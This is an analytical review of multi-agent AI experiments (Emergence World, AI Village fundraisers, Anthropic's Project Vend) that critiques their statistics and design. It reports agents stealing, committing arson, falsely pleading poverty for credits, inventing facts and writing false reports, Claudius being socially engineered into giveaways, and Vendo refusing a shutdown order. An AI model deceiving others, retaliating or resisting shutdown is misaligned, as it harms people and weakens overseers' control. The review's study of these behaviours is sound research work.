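
The researchers included the crime tools to create moral dilemmas, which is reasonable because agents can show restraint only if they have the chance to do something like steal. But an agent that burns down a building may be playing the character in its prompt, so the number of fires is a poor guide to what the same model would do in an office. Comparisons between the four single-model worlds are more informative because all four had the same prompts.

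### Five outcomes

In this study, a crime is a successful punch, theft or arson. Akkil and colleagues give the totals for each world in their announcement of the results. Gizmodo's *Researchers Put AI Models in Charge of a Simulated Society* adds the number of proposals and the approval rates.

| World | Alive at the end | Crimes | Proposals | Approval | Articles added to the constitution | Confirmed deceptions |
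|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 58 | 98% | 32 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 26 | 73% | 12 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 10 | 80% | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 2 | No votes | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 59 | 63% | 15 | 12 |

Agents in the Grok world began attacking each other within hours. At 18:25 on the first day, Blackbox punched Anchor, and Anchor hit back in the same minute. About an hour later, Flora threatened Anchor and then stole Anchor's credits. Five agents had committed violations by the end of the day, and these chains of retaliation continued until the last agent died.

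The Grok and Gemini worlds had similar crime rates, but Grok's agents died and all ten of Gemini's survived, so the crime rate alone doesn't explain the deaths. Grok's agents committed 183 crimes in roughly four days and Gemini's committed 683 in fifteen, or about 46 a day in each world. Agents die only when they run out of energy or the others vote to remove them. A punch therefore can't kill anyone directly, but theft might if it leaves the victim unable to recharge. To explain the deaths, we would need to know whether Grok's agents had lost their credits to thieves, had never earned enough, or had failed to recharge.

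The GPT-5-mini world shows that a low crime rate is not a sign of cooperation. Its agents committed two crimes, made two proposals and never voted. According to the announcement, they failed to take the actions they needed to survive, and all died within seven days.

The researchers labelled the GPT-5-mini world "dysfunction without governance", but they define that label as requiring an intact population. They define collapse as fewer than half of the original agents remaining before the end, and the GPT-5-mini world and the mixed world both meet that definition, as Grok's does.

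### Peace in the Claude world

Claude's agents passed twelve laws on the first day, including a tax on inactive agents, a requirement that research claims be testable and a system of reputation scores. Over the whole run they cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98% of the votes were in favour. Akkil and colleagues treat approval between 55% and 85% as healthy and anything higher as rubber-stamping.

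News reports sometimes misreported these figures. Gizmodo wrote that the Claude world passed 98% of its proposals, and Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, said all 332 votes were in favour. In the paper, 98% is the share of votes in favour, or about 325 of the 332. A proposal needs six votes in favour besides the proposer's, so 325 votes could have passed at most 54 of the 58 proposals, or 93%. Gizmodo's rates for the other worlds are probably shares of votes too.

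The voting rule may also make the agents look more unanimous than they were. A proposal passes automatically at the sixth supporting vote, so if the other three agents oppose it but reach the town hall later, the recorded vote is six to none. The Claude world averaged 5.7 votes per proposal, as expected if voting usually stopped at about six. But the other worlds had the same rule and lower approval, so Claude's agents probably did agree more often.

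An agent loses little by voting for most laws, and it may want its neighbours to support its own proposals later, because getting one accepted raises its influence. The prompt warned agents not to vote for everything, but the constitution made failing to vote a violation of civic duty, so turnout may have been high because agents were obeying the rules. It is also unclear whether the laws changed anyone's behaviour. Akkil and colleagues counted the new articles but did not measure how well agents complied with them, whereas Project Sid's tax experiment measured what agents paid.

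The agents were less cooperative when they asked for help. Several times, an agent said it had no credits and would shut down unless somebody sent it one, when the credit ledger showed it still had some. The researchers found these cases by having Gemini 2.5 Flash classify all 70,489 actions in the five worlds and then checking each suspicious claim against the ledger. They confirmed 18 cases in the Claude world, more than in any other.

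This is a clear failure of cooperation in the strict sense. An agent that begs when it has credits gains at the expense of its donors, and if enough agents do it, donors have less reason to believe one that is starving. But the behavior was less common than the count suggests. One false claim sent to five agents counts as five, and the classifier's 29 flags in the Claude world came from about six episodes. The other 11 flags came from experiments that the agents themselves had declared, in which they spread false claims to see how others would react. Grok's agents also made four confirmed false claims in a much shorter time, so the Claude world was not clearly more dishonest per day.

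The begging also suggests that resources were not very scarce. Some agents asked for credits they didn't need, and nobody died. Agents in the Claude world gave each other an average of 0.81 credits per agent per day, compared with 1.40 in the Gemini world and 4.44 in the mixed world. Claude's agents may have been less generous, or fewer of them may have needed credits.

The agents therefore seem to have kept the peace partly through restraint and partly through conformity, in a town where nobody may have been desperate. The evidence is strongest for restraint. For fifteen days, ten agents had a tool for stealing and a prompt that mentioned it, and none of them used the tool, even though some had roles that encouraged confrontation. It is much less certain whether they would cooperate if doing so required a real sacrifice.

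Two changes to the experiment would help separate these explanations. The researchers could introduce a proposal that enriches its author at everyone else's expense. If the agents approved it as readily as other proposals, their voting would look like conformity. The researchers could also reduce the supply of credits until only seven of the ten agents could recharge. If the agents then took turns or shared their credits, that would be much stronger evidence of cooperation than a long list of laws.

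### Normative drift in the mixed world

In the mixed world, the researchers looked for what they call normative drift, a change in an agent's conduct under the influence of the agents around it. They compared each model's violations per action with its rate in the world where it ran every agent.

| Model | Roles in the mixed world | Violations per 100 actions, own world | Violations per 100 actions, mixed world |
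|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Anchor, Flora, Mira | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Anvil, Blackbox, Genome | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | Horizon, Spark | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kade, Lovely | 0 | 0.04 |

The largest change was in Grok's agents, whose violation rate fell by about 90%. Akkil and colleagues suggest that better-behaved neighbours restrained them. This is possible, but Grok also ran a different set of roles in the mixed world. The rate for the Grok world covers all ten residents, including Anchor and Flora, which helped start the fights there. In the mixed world, Gemini ran Anchor and Flora. Grok still ran Blackbox, the third resident in the first fights, and Blackbox committed nine of the ten violations by Grok's agents.

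The roles may also have made Gemini look worse. In the paper's breakdown of the mixed world, 216 of the 237 violations came from Flora and Mira, a behaviour analyst whose job was to run social experiments on the others. Anchor also ran on Gemini, but its violation rate was 0.6%, compared with Flora's 7.8%. Such a large difference within one model suggests that role, circumstances or chance also mattered a great deal. A better design would run several mixed worlds and rotate the models through the roles, so that Claude sometimes played Flora and Gemini sometimes played Lovely.

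The totals for the mixed world are hard to reconcile. The announcement gives 352 crimes, while the paper's breakdown by agent counts 237 violations, including at least one act of intimidation, which isn't counted as a crime. The breakdown lists 28 fires set by Flora, but a later passage gives 56.

### Kade's retaliation

The change in Claude's behaviour attracted the most attention. In the announcement, Akkil and colleagues write that Claude agents "adopted coercive tactics like intimidation and theft" when they shared a world with agents running on other models, and that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers.

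The evidence is three actions by one Claude agent, Kade. Flora had burned down Kade's home twice and the shared library twice. On the tenth day, Kade confronted Flora with a list of these fires, which the log records as intimidation, and then stole from Flora twice. These were Kade's only violations in 4,122 actions in the mixed world. Lovely, the other Claude agent, committed none.

All three acts were against the agent that had burned Kade's home, so they look more like retaliation than learning to steal. An agent that had adopted Flora's norms would presumably have robbed its other neighbours or burned their homes as well. The paper calls the violations retaliatory, which is more accurate than the announcement. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, retaliation against a cheat can help keep the other players cooperating.

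The numbers are also too small to show that Kade had changed. Kade took 1,826 actions in the Claude world without a violation. If its chance of a violation per action had been the same in both worlds, we would expect about 1.3 violations there, with a 26% chance of seeing none. This calculation treats the three acts as independent, but they came from a single quarrel, so the evidence is even weaker. The more natural explanation for the difference is that nobody burned down Kade's home in the Claude world.

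Akkil's broader explanation, in Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026), is that agents that receive a hug tend to hug others in the next hour, and that crimes spread in the same way. This would be better evidence of drift than Kade's case, because it concerns many small events. But agents in the same place also react to the same things. If Flora sets a fire in a crowded square, two neighbours may start fighting because of the fire without copying each other. To show that crime spreads, the researchers would have to compare agents that experienced or saw a crime with similar agents nearby that didn't.

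### Removing an agent and waiting for another

Crime in the mixed world rose steeply and then levelled off. The paper suggests that the agents may have begun to restrain themselves. The announcement points to a simpler reason, the deaths of seven of the ten agents. That left fewer possible criminals and victims, and Flora and Mira had committed most of the violations.

The agents decided one of the deaths collectively, with Mira casting the deciding vote for its own removal. In its diary, Mira described this as "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". ThePrint, citing the Guardian, reports that other agents had drafted an "agent removal act" because they were worried about the behaviour of Mira and Flora, which had labelled each other romantic partners and set fire to the town hall. This probably happened in the mixed world, since Gemini ran both agents there and the all-Gemini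 world had no deaths.

Mira's removal is some of the best evidence that voting in Emergence World could do more than produce documents. The other agents created a procedure for dealing with a persistent offender and gathered enough votes to use it. But Mira's own vote was decisive, so the case doesn't show that they could have removed an agent that wanted to stay.

The survivors then tried to add a new member, Lux. The town hall marked the proposal as implemented, but Lux never appeared. The survivors still prepared for its arrival for several days. They passed a welcome protocol, and Kade and Lovely published a letter explaining that a fourth member would make the group more robust. Their reasoning was sound, since in standard distributed computing theory a group needs at least four members to reach agreement when one may be lying. Elsewhere, the paper counts a claim about Lux as misinformation,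 but an agent that believed the town hall's record would have been repeating an official error, much like the Village agents that trusted their shared notes about a document nobody could find.

Credits were also very unequally distributed among the survivors. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is zero when everyone has the same amount, was 0.59 in the mixed world and 0.48 in the Claude world. The usual formula gives at most 0.67 for three agents, so the mixed world's 0.59 is close to the maximum and implies that one survivor held about 90% of the credits. The mixed world had the most gifts per agent, but its credits were still far from equally distributed at the end.

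### How much of this needed fifteen days

The fifteen days appear to have been real days, not simulated ones. Akkil and colleagues say in the project's repository that the town's clock follows real time, and the paper's daily totals cover every date from 29 March to 14 April. That is fifteen full days plus part of a day at each end.

Akkil and colleagues argue that dynamics like these emerge only over long periods and that short tests miss them, but some of their results appeared within days. On the first date, the classifier flagged 51 violations in the Grok world, 14 in the Gemini world, five in the mixed world and none in the other two. These raw counts include attempts and false alarms, but they already separate the most violent worlds from the most peaceful. Grok's agents were dead after little more than four days and GPT-5-mini's within seven. The authors themselves say the worlds had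 diverged within the first week.

The Grok run's length of four days also depended on the designers' settings, so it doesn't show how long a society of Grok agents takes to fail in general. The same agents might have lasted for weeks if each had started with 30 credits instead of three, or died in two days if energy had fallen twice as fast.

Other results took more than a week to appear. The classifier found nothing suspicious in the Claude world for the first nine dates. Its first two flags came on 7 April, and 27 more followed over the next week. A seven-day test would have missed the false pleas for credits, and the town would have looked perfectly honest. Kade retaliated on the tenth day. On the twelfth, Lovely published a statistical analysis of the town's conflicts. It built on four earlier papers by residents, including one by Kade, and included four predictions to be scored later.

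Early crime was also a poor guide to which agents would survive. By 4 April, the classifier had flagged 249 violations in the Gemini world and 127 in the mixed world, yet all ten Gemini agents survived and seven agents in the mixed world died.

The authors draw different lessons about early warning in the paper and the announcement. The paper says predicting long-run outcomes from the first days looks feasible and would give operators time to intervene. The announcement says societies of agents reach sudden tipping points, so monitoring and intervention may be too slow. The crime figures don't settle the question, because crime in the Gemini world grew fairly steadily, with no obvious tipping point, and five runs are too few to test any method of prediction.

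### Repeats, models and commercial interest

Akkil and colleagues say that the broad outcome of each configuration was consistent across repeated runs, though the exact numbers varied. But they give the number of repeats only as "several", and the strength of the evidence depends on that number. If the Grok world collapsed in three out of three runs, a true collapse rate as low as 37% would still be compatible with the result at the usual 5% level. If it collapsed in ten out of ten, that lower limit would be 74%. The researchers also chose which run to present as representative of each configuration, and almost all the detailed figures come from those five runs.

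The models were not equally matched. Claude Sonnet is Anthropic's middle tier, above the smaller Haiku, although the paper describes all the models as cheaper versions of similar cost and mentions the "Fast", "Flash" and "mini" variants. The most orderly world, Claude's, may therefore have had the strongest model, and the first to collapse, Grok's, had a version without extended reasoning. The planned second season includes Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and a reasoning version of Grok, which should make the comparison fairer.

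Emergence AI also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. In its announcement, the company argues that training alone cannot reliably constrain autonomous agents and that they need "formally verified safety architectures", meaning software that mathematically checks whether an action is allowed before carrying it out. Gizmodo points out that the company sells such a product.

The study gives some support to the general idea, since agents committed hundreds of crimes even though their prompts described these acts as illegal. A program that blocked every use of the arson tool would have prevented all the fires. But the researchers never ran a world with that protection, and it would not have stopped an agent from lying about its credits. Blocking crimes also would not have taught GPT-5-mini's agents to recharge.

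Outsiders could check many of these points by counting the agents' actions in the logs. The paper says the logs of the representative runs will be released, but in June 2026 the repository still listed the full record of tool calls as "coming soon".

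## Human help, human pressure and the outside audience

The agents in Emergence World read real news but never had to deal with people. In the AI Village and Anthropic's shop, people corrected the agents, distracted them, bought from them and sometimes rescued them, even though the operators describe much of the agents' work as autonomous. This involvement made the agents look sometimes more and sometimes less capable than they were.

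### The open chat

From April 2025, anyone watching the Village could write in the agents' group chat. Binksmith says the chat stayed open until August, but Tekofsky writes that AI Digest closed it midway through the merchandise contest, which ran in June and July. She lists the contest's sales among the results agents achieved with the chat closed, but some of those sales may have come while viewers could still help.

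Viewers often noticed errors that the agents had missed. In *Season 1 Recap*, Tekofsky describes how Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a thank-you email to a donor and made up the address. A viewer had to explain that debugging would not make the email arrive. Viewers also influenced strategy. When venues did not reply about the park event, one viewer suggested that emails signed "Claude 3.7 Sonnet" looked like spam. The agents then adopted human pseudonyms, and o3 became Olivia Zhao, as Binksmith recalled on The Cognitive Revolution.

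Other viewers wasted the agents' time. They asked for a four-day itinerary for Warsaw, games of Wordle and mathematics exercises in Spanish, and they inspired the agents to attempt an OnlyFans page. AI Digest had to start moderating the chat earlier than planned. Claude Opus 4 kept a list in its memory of which viewers were helpful and which it should not trust. The list was useful because the chat did not mark staff messages, so the agents had to remember who could fix things.

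Binksmith explains that the early agents needed this help to make progress. Once newer models could work without it, AI Digest closed the chat to be more confident that the agents' strategies were their own. People can still email the agents, but the agents often don't read the messages or act on them.

### What the operators still do

Staff send the agents one to four steering messages in a 20-hour week. Binksmith says they write when a technical fault forces them to pause the Village, or when the agents are understandably confused about their environment or have strayed far from the goal. The number of messages is a poor measure of their effect, since a single suggestion to use a park in 2025 ended a venue search that had gone on for weeks.

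The staff also help the agents in ways that message counts don't include. In the 2025 interview, Binksmith said the prompts contained no reminder of the overall goal, and the agents had kept to it for 30 days after a single message. By June 2026, every prompt included a reminder. If agents now stay on task longer, the reminder may be part of the reason. The Gemini models get an extra instruction to look up a button's coordinates before clicking, and DeepSeek-V3.2 has a script for using Gmail.

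Some human interventions fix problems that the operators created. In 2025, the staff did not give agents the passwords to their own Google accounts, because the agents might have revealed them on the live stream. A logged-out agent therefore needed a human to log it back in. Agents repeatedly messaged the chat, emailed the help desk and asked other agents to email it too. An observer could not tell how long they would have kept trying without a reply.

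Removing an agent protects the others from disruption. During the first fundraiser, the staff replaced GPT-4o, which kept pausing itself, with GPT-4.1. The new agent wrote false reports about what the others were doing, so the staff asked it to go to sleep. Such removals can make a group look more cooperative even if the remaining agents behave as they did before.

The outreach rule protects people outside the Village. Before an agent contacts a stranger or posts on a website meant for humans, it must submit the recipient and the text to the staff, who approve the request only if the message would give the recipient substantial value. AI Digest introduced the rule because agents overestimated that value or ignored it. Agents had also sent fabricated claims to charities, and some recipients had treated their thank-you emails as spam. Because the staff now screen messages, a lack of spam no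 longer shows that the agents have learned restraint, and the requests the staff refuse are better evidence of whether they have.

### Two fundraisers

In April 2025, the staff asked four agents to choose a charity and raise as much money as they could. After a short discussion of cost-effectiveness, the agents picked Helen Keller International, which provides vitamin A supplements to children. They later added the Malaria Consortium for European donors. Claude Sonnet 3.7 did most of the successful work. It set up the first donation page, ran a Twitter account that gained hundreds of followers, answered questions from the public and sent out a press release. According to a summary written by a Claude model and published by AI Digest, the best-received posts featured mosquito executives panicking about donations for malaria prevention.

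The other agents contributed less. o1 tried to build a reputation by commenting on Reddit, which suspended it as a bot. Several agents typed email subjects into the recipient field. The agents could rarely open one another's documents, although Gemini 2.5 Pro once got around this by sharing an image through another service. After 38 days, they had raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium, or $1,984 in total.

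On 2 April 2026, the staff set the same goal for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and recommended choosing a well-known charity. The agents chose Doctors Without Borders. They collected donations through Every.org, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) announced on a forum for bots.

The agents mistakenly thought they had to beat $232, a figure they had found on one of the 2025 pages. Four agents failed to catch the error even though they could search the Village's history. AI Digest's *Choose a charity and raise as much money as you can* (2026) reports that Binksmith corrected them on 14 April, when they had raised about $300 and were celebrating. One of the agents, gemini-3-1-pro, then told readers about the mistake in *We Need ~$2,000 to Beat Last Year's AI Village Record!* Without the correction, the agents might have spent the rest of the campaign believing they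 had already won.

The next day, Tekofsky urged them to do more than post links. By the end, they had made a 29-page campaign site, two games, two videos and a poem that would unlock when donations reached $500. The extra work did not visibly speed up donations, which averaged about $25 a day before the correction and about $21 a day afterwards, and totaled $510.

The agents also had human help, even with the chat closed. A viewer called Minuteandone told GPT-5.4 that it could open a YouTube channel, which it had assumed was impossible. The same viewer suggested making a game and reported that links under the videos were cut off and that a thank-you letter generator was misleading. The agents fixed both faults.

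| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Raised | $1,984 | $510 |
| Donors | 26, if nobody gave to both charities | 17 |
| Average per donor | $76 | $30 |
| Length | 38 days | About three weeks |
| Charities | Helen Keller International, Malaria Consortium | Doctors Without Borders |
| Donation site | JustGiving | Every.org |
| Viewers | In the agents' chat | Outside the chat |
| Contact with strangers | No approval needed | Approval tool from 14 April |
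| Promotion | Mostly to people | Mostly to other AI agents |

The donor count for 2025 comes from the agents' appeal, *Last Chance to Make a Difference!*, which lists 17 supporters for one charity and nine for the other. If the 17 donors in 2026 had given as much on average as the 2025 donors, they would have raised about $1,300. Smaller gifts therefore explain more of the fall than the drop in donor numbers. Chance also matters a great deal with so few donors, since one $500 gift would have nearly doubled the 2026 total.

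Tekofsky attributes the fall mainly to lower audience interest. The main donors in 2025 were people who followed the agents' progress, and fewer people were excited to follow it a year later. Viewers could no longer talk to the agents in the chat, and an AI-run fundraiser was less of a novelty once many people were using agents at work. The 2025 viewers had both helped the agents and donated, so closing the chat may have reduced donations as well as advice.

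The agents of 2026 also spent much of their effort on other AI agents, who were unlikely to donate. They had just spent a week talking to agents outside the Village, and they kept doing so during the fundraiser. On ClawPrint, a small blogging site for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. The outreach rule may have encouraged this, because agents need approval to approach people but not other AIs. But the rule can't be the original cause, because the approval tool arrived in the middle of the campaign. On the tool's first day, a bug also lost all the agents' requests.

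We can't tell from the two totals which group was better at raising money. Suppose people who already followed the Village gave $1,700 in 2025 and $100 in 2026. The older agents would then have raised $284 from new donors, and the newer agents $410. The newer agents would have raised 44% more from new donors, despite raising only about a quarter as much overall. The real split could just as well favour the older agents. To find out, AI Digest would need to know how each donor heard of the campaign. Even with that information, the comparison would be imperfect because the campaigns had different charities, lengths and rules.

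Some of these differences reflect the agents' own choices. Opus chose to write so many comments on ClawPrint, and better judgement about where to find donors would probably have helped. The 2026 campaign is reasonable evidence of this poor judgement, although the total it raised is not a fair measure of the agents' ability.

### The people behind the shop

In the first phase of Project Vend, Claudius could pay Andon Labs by the hour to restock or inspect the shop, and could ask the company's staff questions for free. In the second phase, people still delivered the goods and filled the shelves. Anthropic also kept Claudius from paying suppliers directly, so it had to check with a human before every purchase. The human could block a bad order, but Claudius could still sell the goods too cheaply.

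Anthropic acknowledges that the agents needed "a great deal of human support", including help to get out of bad deals with customers. The shop's profits therefore depend partly on how one counts this labour. As a hypothetical example, if a shop made a weekly profit of $150 with five hours of unpaid human help, paying the helpers $30 an hour would use up the entire profit. Any claim that an agent can run a business at a profit needs the actual hours of human help and what they would cost.

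The staff also concealed some of their part in the first phase, which may have confused the agent. On 31 March 2025, Claudius invented a conversation about restocking with a "Sarah" at Andon Labs. When a real employee objected, Claudius threatened to look for another restocking service. The next morning, it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. It returned to normal only after inventing a meeting in which Anthropic's security team explained the episode as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic does not know what caused the confusion, but notes that the setup was somewhat deceptive. For example, Claudius had been told that it was using email when it was using Slack.

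### Customers who tried to break it

Anthropic's employees were unusual customers who tried to make Claudius misbehave as soon as they could talk to it. It refused to sell dangerous items, but it gave out many discount codes, let customers use them to lower prices it had already quoted, and gave away a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. Employees also gave it good business advice. One suggested taking advance orders for unusual products, and Claudius started a "Custom Concierge" service to do this.

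In the second phase, employees tried to buy gold bars below the market price and persuaded Claudius to end all its messages with a particular emoji. They also disrupted the vote on a name for Claudius's new manager. An employee called Mihir proposed "Big Dawg", and a colleague claimed, without evidence, that their entire part of the company had voted for it. Claudius believed the colleague, who then suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir". Claudius then announced that Mihir himself had been elected CEO. The people running the project had to give the job to Seymour Cash, the agent they had intended for it.

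This case shows a weakness in Claudius, which accepted a claim about other people's votes and confused naming an agent with appointing a manager. But most shops don't hold such votes, and few have customers who would spend their workday trying to rig one. The agents also didn't recover on their own.

After several months, Anthropic's employees were losing interest in these tricks, so the company brought in Wall Street Journal reporters to test the setups from both phases. Joanna Stern, the newspaper's technology columnist, led the trial, according to WBUR's *Letting an AI bot run a vending machine* (2025). *Anthropic's Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine* (Wilkins) reports that Claudius ordered a PlayStation 5 and live fish and at one point offered everything for free. The newspaper ended the trial after three weeks. By then Claudius had lost more than $1,000. *AI vending machine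 lost $1,000 to social engineering* (Toohey, 2025) attributes the loss to reporters who tricked it into giving things away.

The loss shows that determined people could exploit the agent, which is what Anthropic wanted to test, but it is a poor predictor of what the same agent would lose in an ordinary office. Suppose Claudius gives in to one in four attempts to get something for free. If one customer in 100 tries, it gives away one item for every 400 customers. If half of them try, it gives away one for every eight, fifty times as many, even though it is no easier to persuade. Reporters can also learn from each other's successful tricks, which would raise the success rate.

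Later agents seem harder to trick, at least in some ways. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes a test in which about 25 Fortune journalists asked Andon Labs' agent Vendo to obtain supplies for a conference. One used Claude to forge a letter from the hotel that mentioned senior Fortune staff, but Vendo refused the request. It also turned down orders for firearms and marijuana. But it struggled with the number of requests, losing track of several orders, recording items as bought when they weren't, and ordering everything the night before the conference.

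Vendo also refused when a journalist told it to shut itself down and hand control to a human. This may have been sensible, since a customer should not be able to close a shop. But the same caution could lead an agent to reject a genuine order from its operator. Operators therefore need a way to intervene that customers can't imitate and that works without the agent's consent.

### Biases in both directions

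Human help most affects measures of how long an agent can keep working. Suppose an agent working alone has a 10% chance each week of getting stuck for good. Its chance of lasting ten weeks is about 35%. If a human rescues it nine times out of ten, the weekly risk falls to 1%, and its chance of lasting ten weeks rises to about 90%. An observer who didn't know about the rescues could overestimate how reliable the agent is on its own.

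Playful pressure has the opposite effect on measures such as profit, because it exposes the agent to far more manipulation than most customers would attempt. But a public shop known for giving things away could attract people who want to make money from it, and they might be more persistent than employees who do it for fun.

A shop can look too durable because people keep rescuing it and too unprofitable because people keep tricking it. These biases don't cancel out, so the results don't show how the shop would perform without the rescues and tricks. Both biases can also change over time, as the pressure on Claudius did when employees grew tired of asking for discounts.

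### What an intervention log should record

Operators could make these effects easier to judge by logging every human intervention. The correction during the second fundraiser shows what an entry might contain.

| To record | Example |
|---|---|
| Date and channel | 14 April 2026, group chat |
| Person and role | Adam Binksmith, operator |
| Whether the agents had asked | No request known |
| State beforehand | About $300 raised; agents believed the record was $232 |
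| What the person supplied | The true 2025 total |
| What changed | Agents set a new target of more than $2,000 |

Staff messages are already visible in the Village's chat, and AI Digest has given researchers access to more than a year of agent transcripts. A complete log would also cover unannounced help, such as restoring a login, changing a prompt or filtering viewers' messages. For outreach, it would include refused requests and how long the agents waited for an answer. A shop's log would add the hours of physical work, the purchases a human stopped, and every attempt to get a discount, including the failed ones, which are needed to calculate how often the agent gives in.

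The log should also record donors, customers and participants, and note whether they already followed the project. Tekofsky says that Village viewers often served as the agents' audience and customers even after the chat closed. Revenue alone doesn't distinguish sales to loyal viewers from sales to strangers, and only sales to strangers show that the agents can find customers.

Operators should also record when they saw a problem and left it alone. The Village staff often don't intervene when agents stray from a goal, because they want to see what happens next. These are the best available comparison for the cases where operators stepped in to help, because they show how often agents recover on their own.

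## What a single uncontrolled run can establish

A complete intervention log would show how much people contributed to a result, but an agent's behavior also depends on its model, accumulated memory, teammates, scaffold, goal and the date. Chance matters too, because a language model can answer the same prompt in different ways. An experimenter would change one of these factors and keep the rest fixed, but most long deployments change several at once, so a difference between two agents or two months has many possible explanations.

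### Causes that change together

People usually credit newer models when the Village's agents behave better. Tekofsky contrasts o3, which invented resources, with GPT-5.2, which did not. This comparison doesn't separate the model's effect from other changes, because by the time GPT-5.2 joined in late 2025, the agents ran for more hours a day, viewers could no longer write in the chat, and the group was larger. The model is still the most likely explanation, because o3 invented things so often.

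Agents that run on the same model can come to differ in what they remember. *Agentopia on a Consumer GPU* (2026) describes three runs of a small simulated society. By week 40, one character, Aaron Whitfield, had quite different memories in each run. In the first they focused on family guilt caused by deadlines, in the second on writing as a form of avoidance, and in the third on conversations that led to a promised visit. The researchers do not claim that these memories changed Aaron's later behaviour.

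An agent's teammates or scaffold can make it look worse than it is. According to Tekofsky, Gemini 2.5 Pro's complaints about broken interfaces led other agents to doubt their own computers. Tekofsky also points out that an agent able to send email through a direct tool might struggle to do it by clicking through Gmail. An agent that ignores a teammate's email may therefore be having trouble with the interface rather than being uncooperative.

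The Village now allows a rough comparison of agents with and without human visitors. *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident*, a post from the project's staff, lists 27 agents in the main Village and 11 in a side Village that is open to humans. Any difference between the two could come from the visitors or from the size of the group. The same post reports that in 2026 the agents sometimes agreed to collaborate and sometimes committed to competing, and that the staff do not yet know why. The wording of each goal is one possible explanation. The date also matters, because the second fundraiser took place when an AI asking for donations was no longer new.

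All of these influences except the model can change in a single afternoon. AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026) reproduces the 22 June message that moved every agent into one chat room and told them to help Gemini 2.5 Pro. AI Village adds that the other agents could take over Gemini's computer on request. Gemini soon gave up its belief in a hostile adversary. Its model had not changed, so the belief was not a fixed property of the model. But Gemini also had a new goal, a new room, the attention of the whole group and, by the end, a new entry in its memory, and we can't tell from one afternoon which of these changes were necessary for it to give up the belief.

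### Whether, how often and why

One run is enough to show that something can happen. The search for o3's contact list proves that agents don't always notice when a teammate has made something up. Tekofsky calls the events of the Village "existence proofs" in this sense and contrasts them with controlled measurements.

Estimating how often agents believe something another agent made up requires counting every time an agent made something up in front of the others. The contact list became famous because the other agents believed it existed. If they had ignored twenty other made-up things, few people would have written about those.

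A claim about causes needs a comparison. Tekofsky attributes the spread of the belief to sycophantic agreement, meaning the agents went along with whatever a teammate said, but they may simply have been carrying out a task o3 set. The staff could tell the two explanations apart by rerunning the same day several times, with o3 assigning the search in half the runs and only mentioning the list in the others.

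Logs can sometimes show what caused a particular event, as when Tekofsky traced Gemini 3.1's fear of "context collapse" to a memory compression. This is good evidence about that one note, but not that compression usually makes notes more dramatic.

An operator also learns more from a single run in which agents fail to cooperate than from one in which they succeed. If agents break an agreement over a shared budget even once, the operator has a reason to add a safeguard. Seeing them keep it once is little evidence that they would do so nearly every time, which is what the operator needs to know.

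### The arithmetic of one run

Suppose that a group of agents keeps a costly agreement in the only run anyone has made. The exact 95% confidence interval for the probability of this happening goes from 2.5% to 100%. The lower end is the probability at which a single success would itself be a 2.5% fluke. When all n runs have the same result, the lower bound L satisfies

Lⁿ = 0.025, so L = 0.025^(1/n)

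Five successes in five runs therefore give a lower bound of 48%, and twenty in twenty give 83%. A one-sided bound, which puts the whole 5% on the low side, is a little higher, at 55% for five runs.

The same calculation applies to things that did not happen. *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident* reports that the agents never turned to desperate strategies when the staff gave them impossible tasks, such as reducing global poverty and suffering. If we treat these as two independent trials, the true rate of desperate strategies could still be as high as 84%. The staff suggest that the agents stayed calm because nobody rewards or selects them for success. That may well be right, but if so, the result may not carry over to agents in training.

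An operator would need 59 runs without a given failure to be 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than one run in twenty, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Binksmith put the cost of the Village at about $10,000 a month in June 2026, so 59 month-long runs would cost about $590,000.

These intervals also assume that observers chose the event before looking at the run. If they instead watch for any of 100 striking behaviours, each with an independent 1% chance of appearing in a run, they will see at least one in about 63% of runs.

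### Why 27 agents are not 27 observations

It is tempting to treat each agent as a separate trial. But agents in one group read the same chat, pursue the same goal and live through the same technical faults. The design effect measures how much information this costs:

D = 1 + (n − 1)ρ

Here n is the number of agents, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two agents in the same group over many imagined repeats of the run. Dividing n by D gives the number of independent agents that would provide as much information about the average. For 27 agents and a correlation of 0.5, D is 1 + 26 × 0.5 = 14, so the 27 agents provide about as much information as two independent ones.

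The value of 0.5 for the correlation ρ is an assumption. If ρ were only 0.1, the agents would provide as much information as between seven and eight independent ones. A single group is not enough to estimate ρ, because whatever all 27 agents share is constant within the group, and only other groups would show that it could have been different. Adding agents hardly helps either, since at a correlation of 0.5 even 1,200 agents would be equivalent to only about two independent ones.

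The main Village also has 27 different models. A claim about any one of them, such as that Claude Opus 5 is honest with teammates, can be based on only one agent.

A long record can contain few independent observations. According to AI Digest's profile, Gemini 2.5 Pro has completed 10,281 computer sessions, but each began with notes from earlier ones, so the sessions are not independent. The agent also posted near-identical messages beginning "I will wait" hundreds of times. An analyst who counted each message as a separate failure to act would have hundreds of data points from what may have been a few loops. If an agent received a cooperation score every week for a year, and each week's score had a correlation of 0.9 with the next, the 52 scores would estimate its long-run average about as precisely as three independent scores.

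### The comparisons that exist

Several projects have made comparisons that hold at least some of these things fixed.

| Comparison | Held fixed | Changed on purpose | Also different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second Claude Opus 4.5 in the Village | Model, dates, surrounding group | Scaffold | Memory and reputation |
| #best and #rest chat rooms | Dates, most of the scaffold | Strength of the models | Number of agents, age of their memories, sometimes the goal |
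| Single agents on Village goals | Goal | Presence of teammates | Probably total effort |
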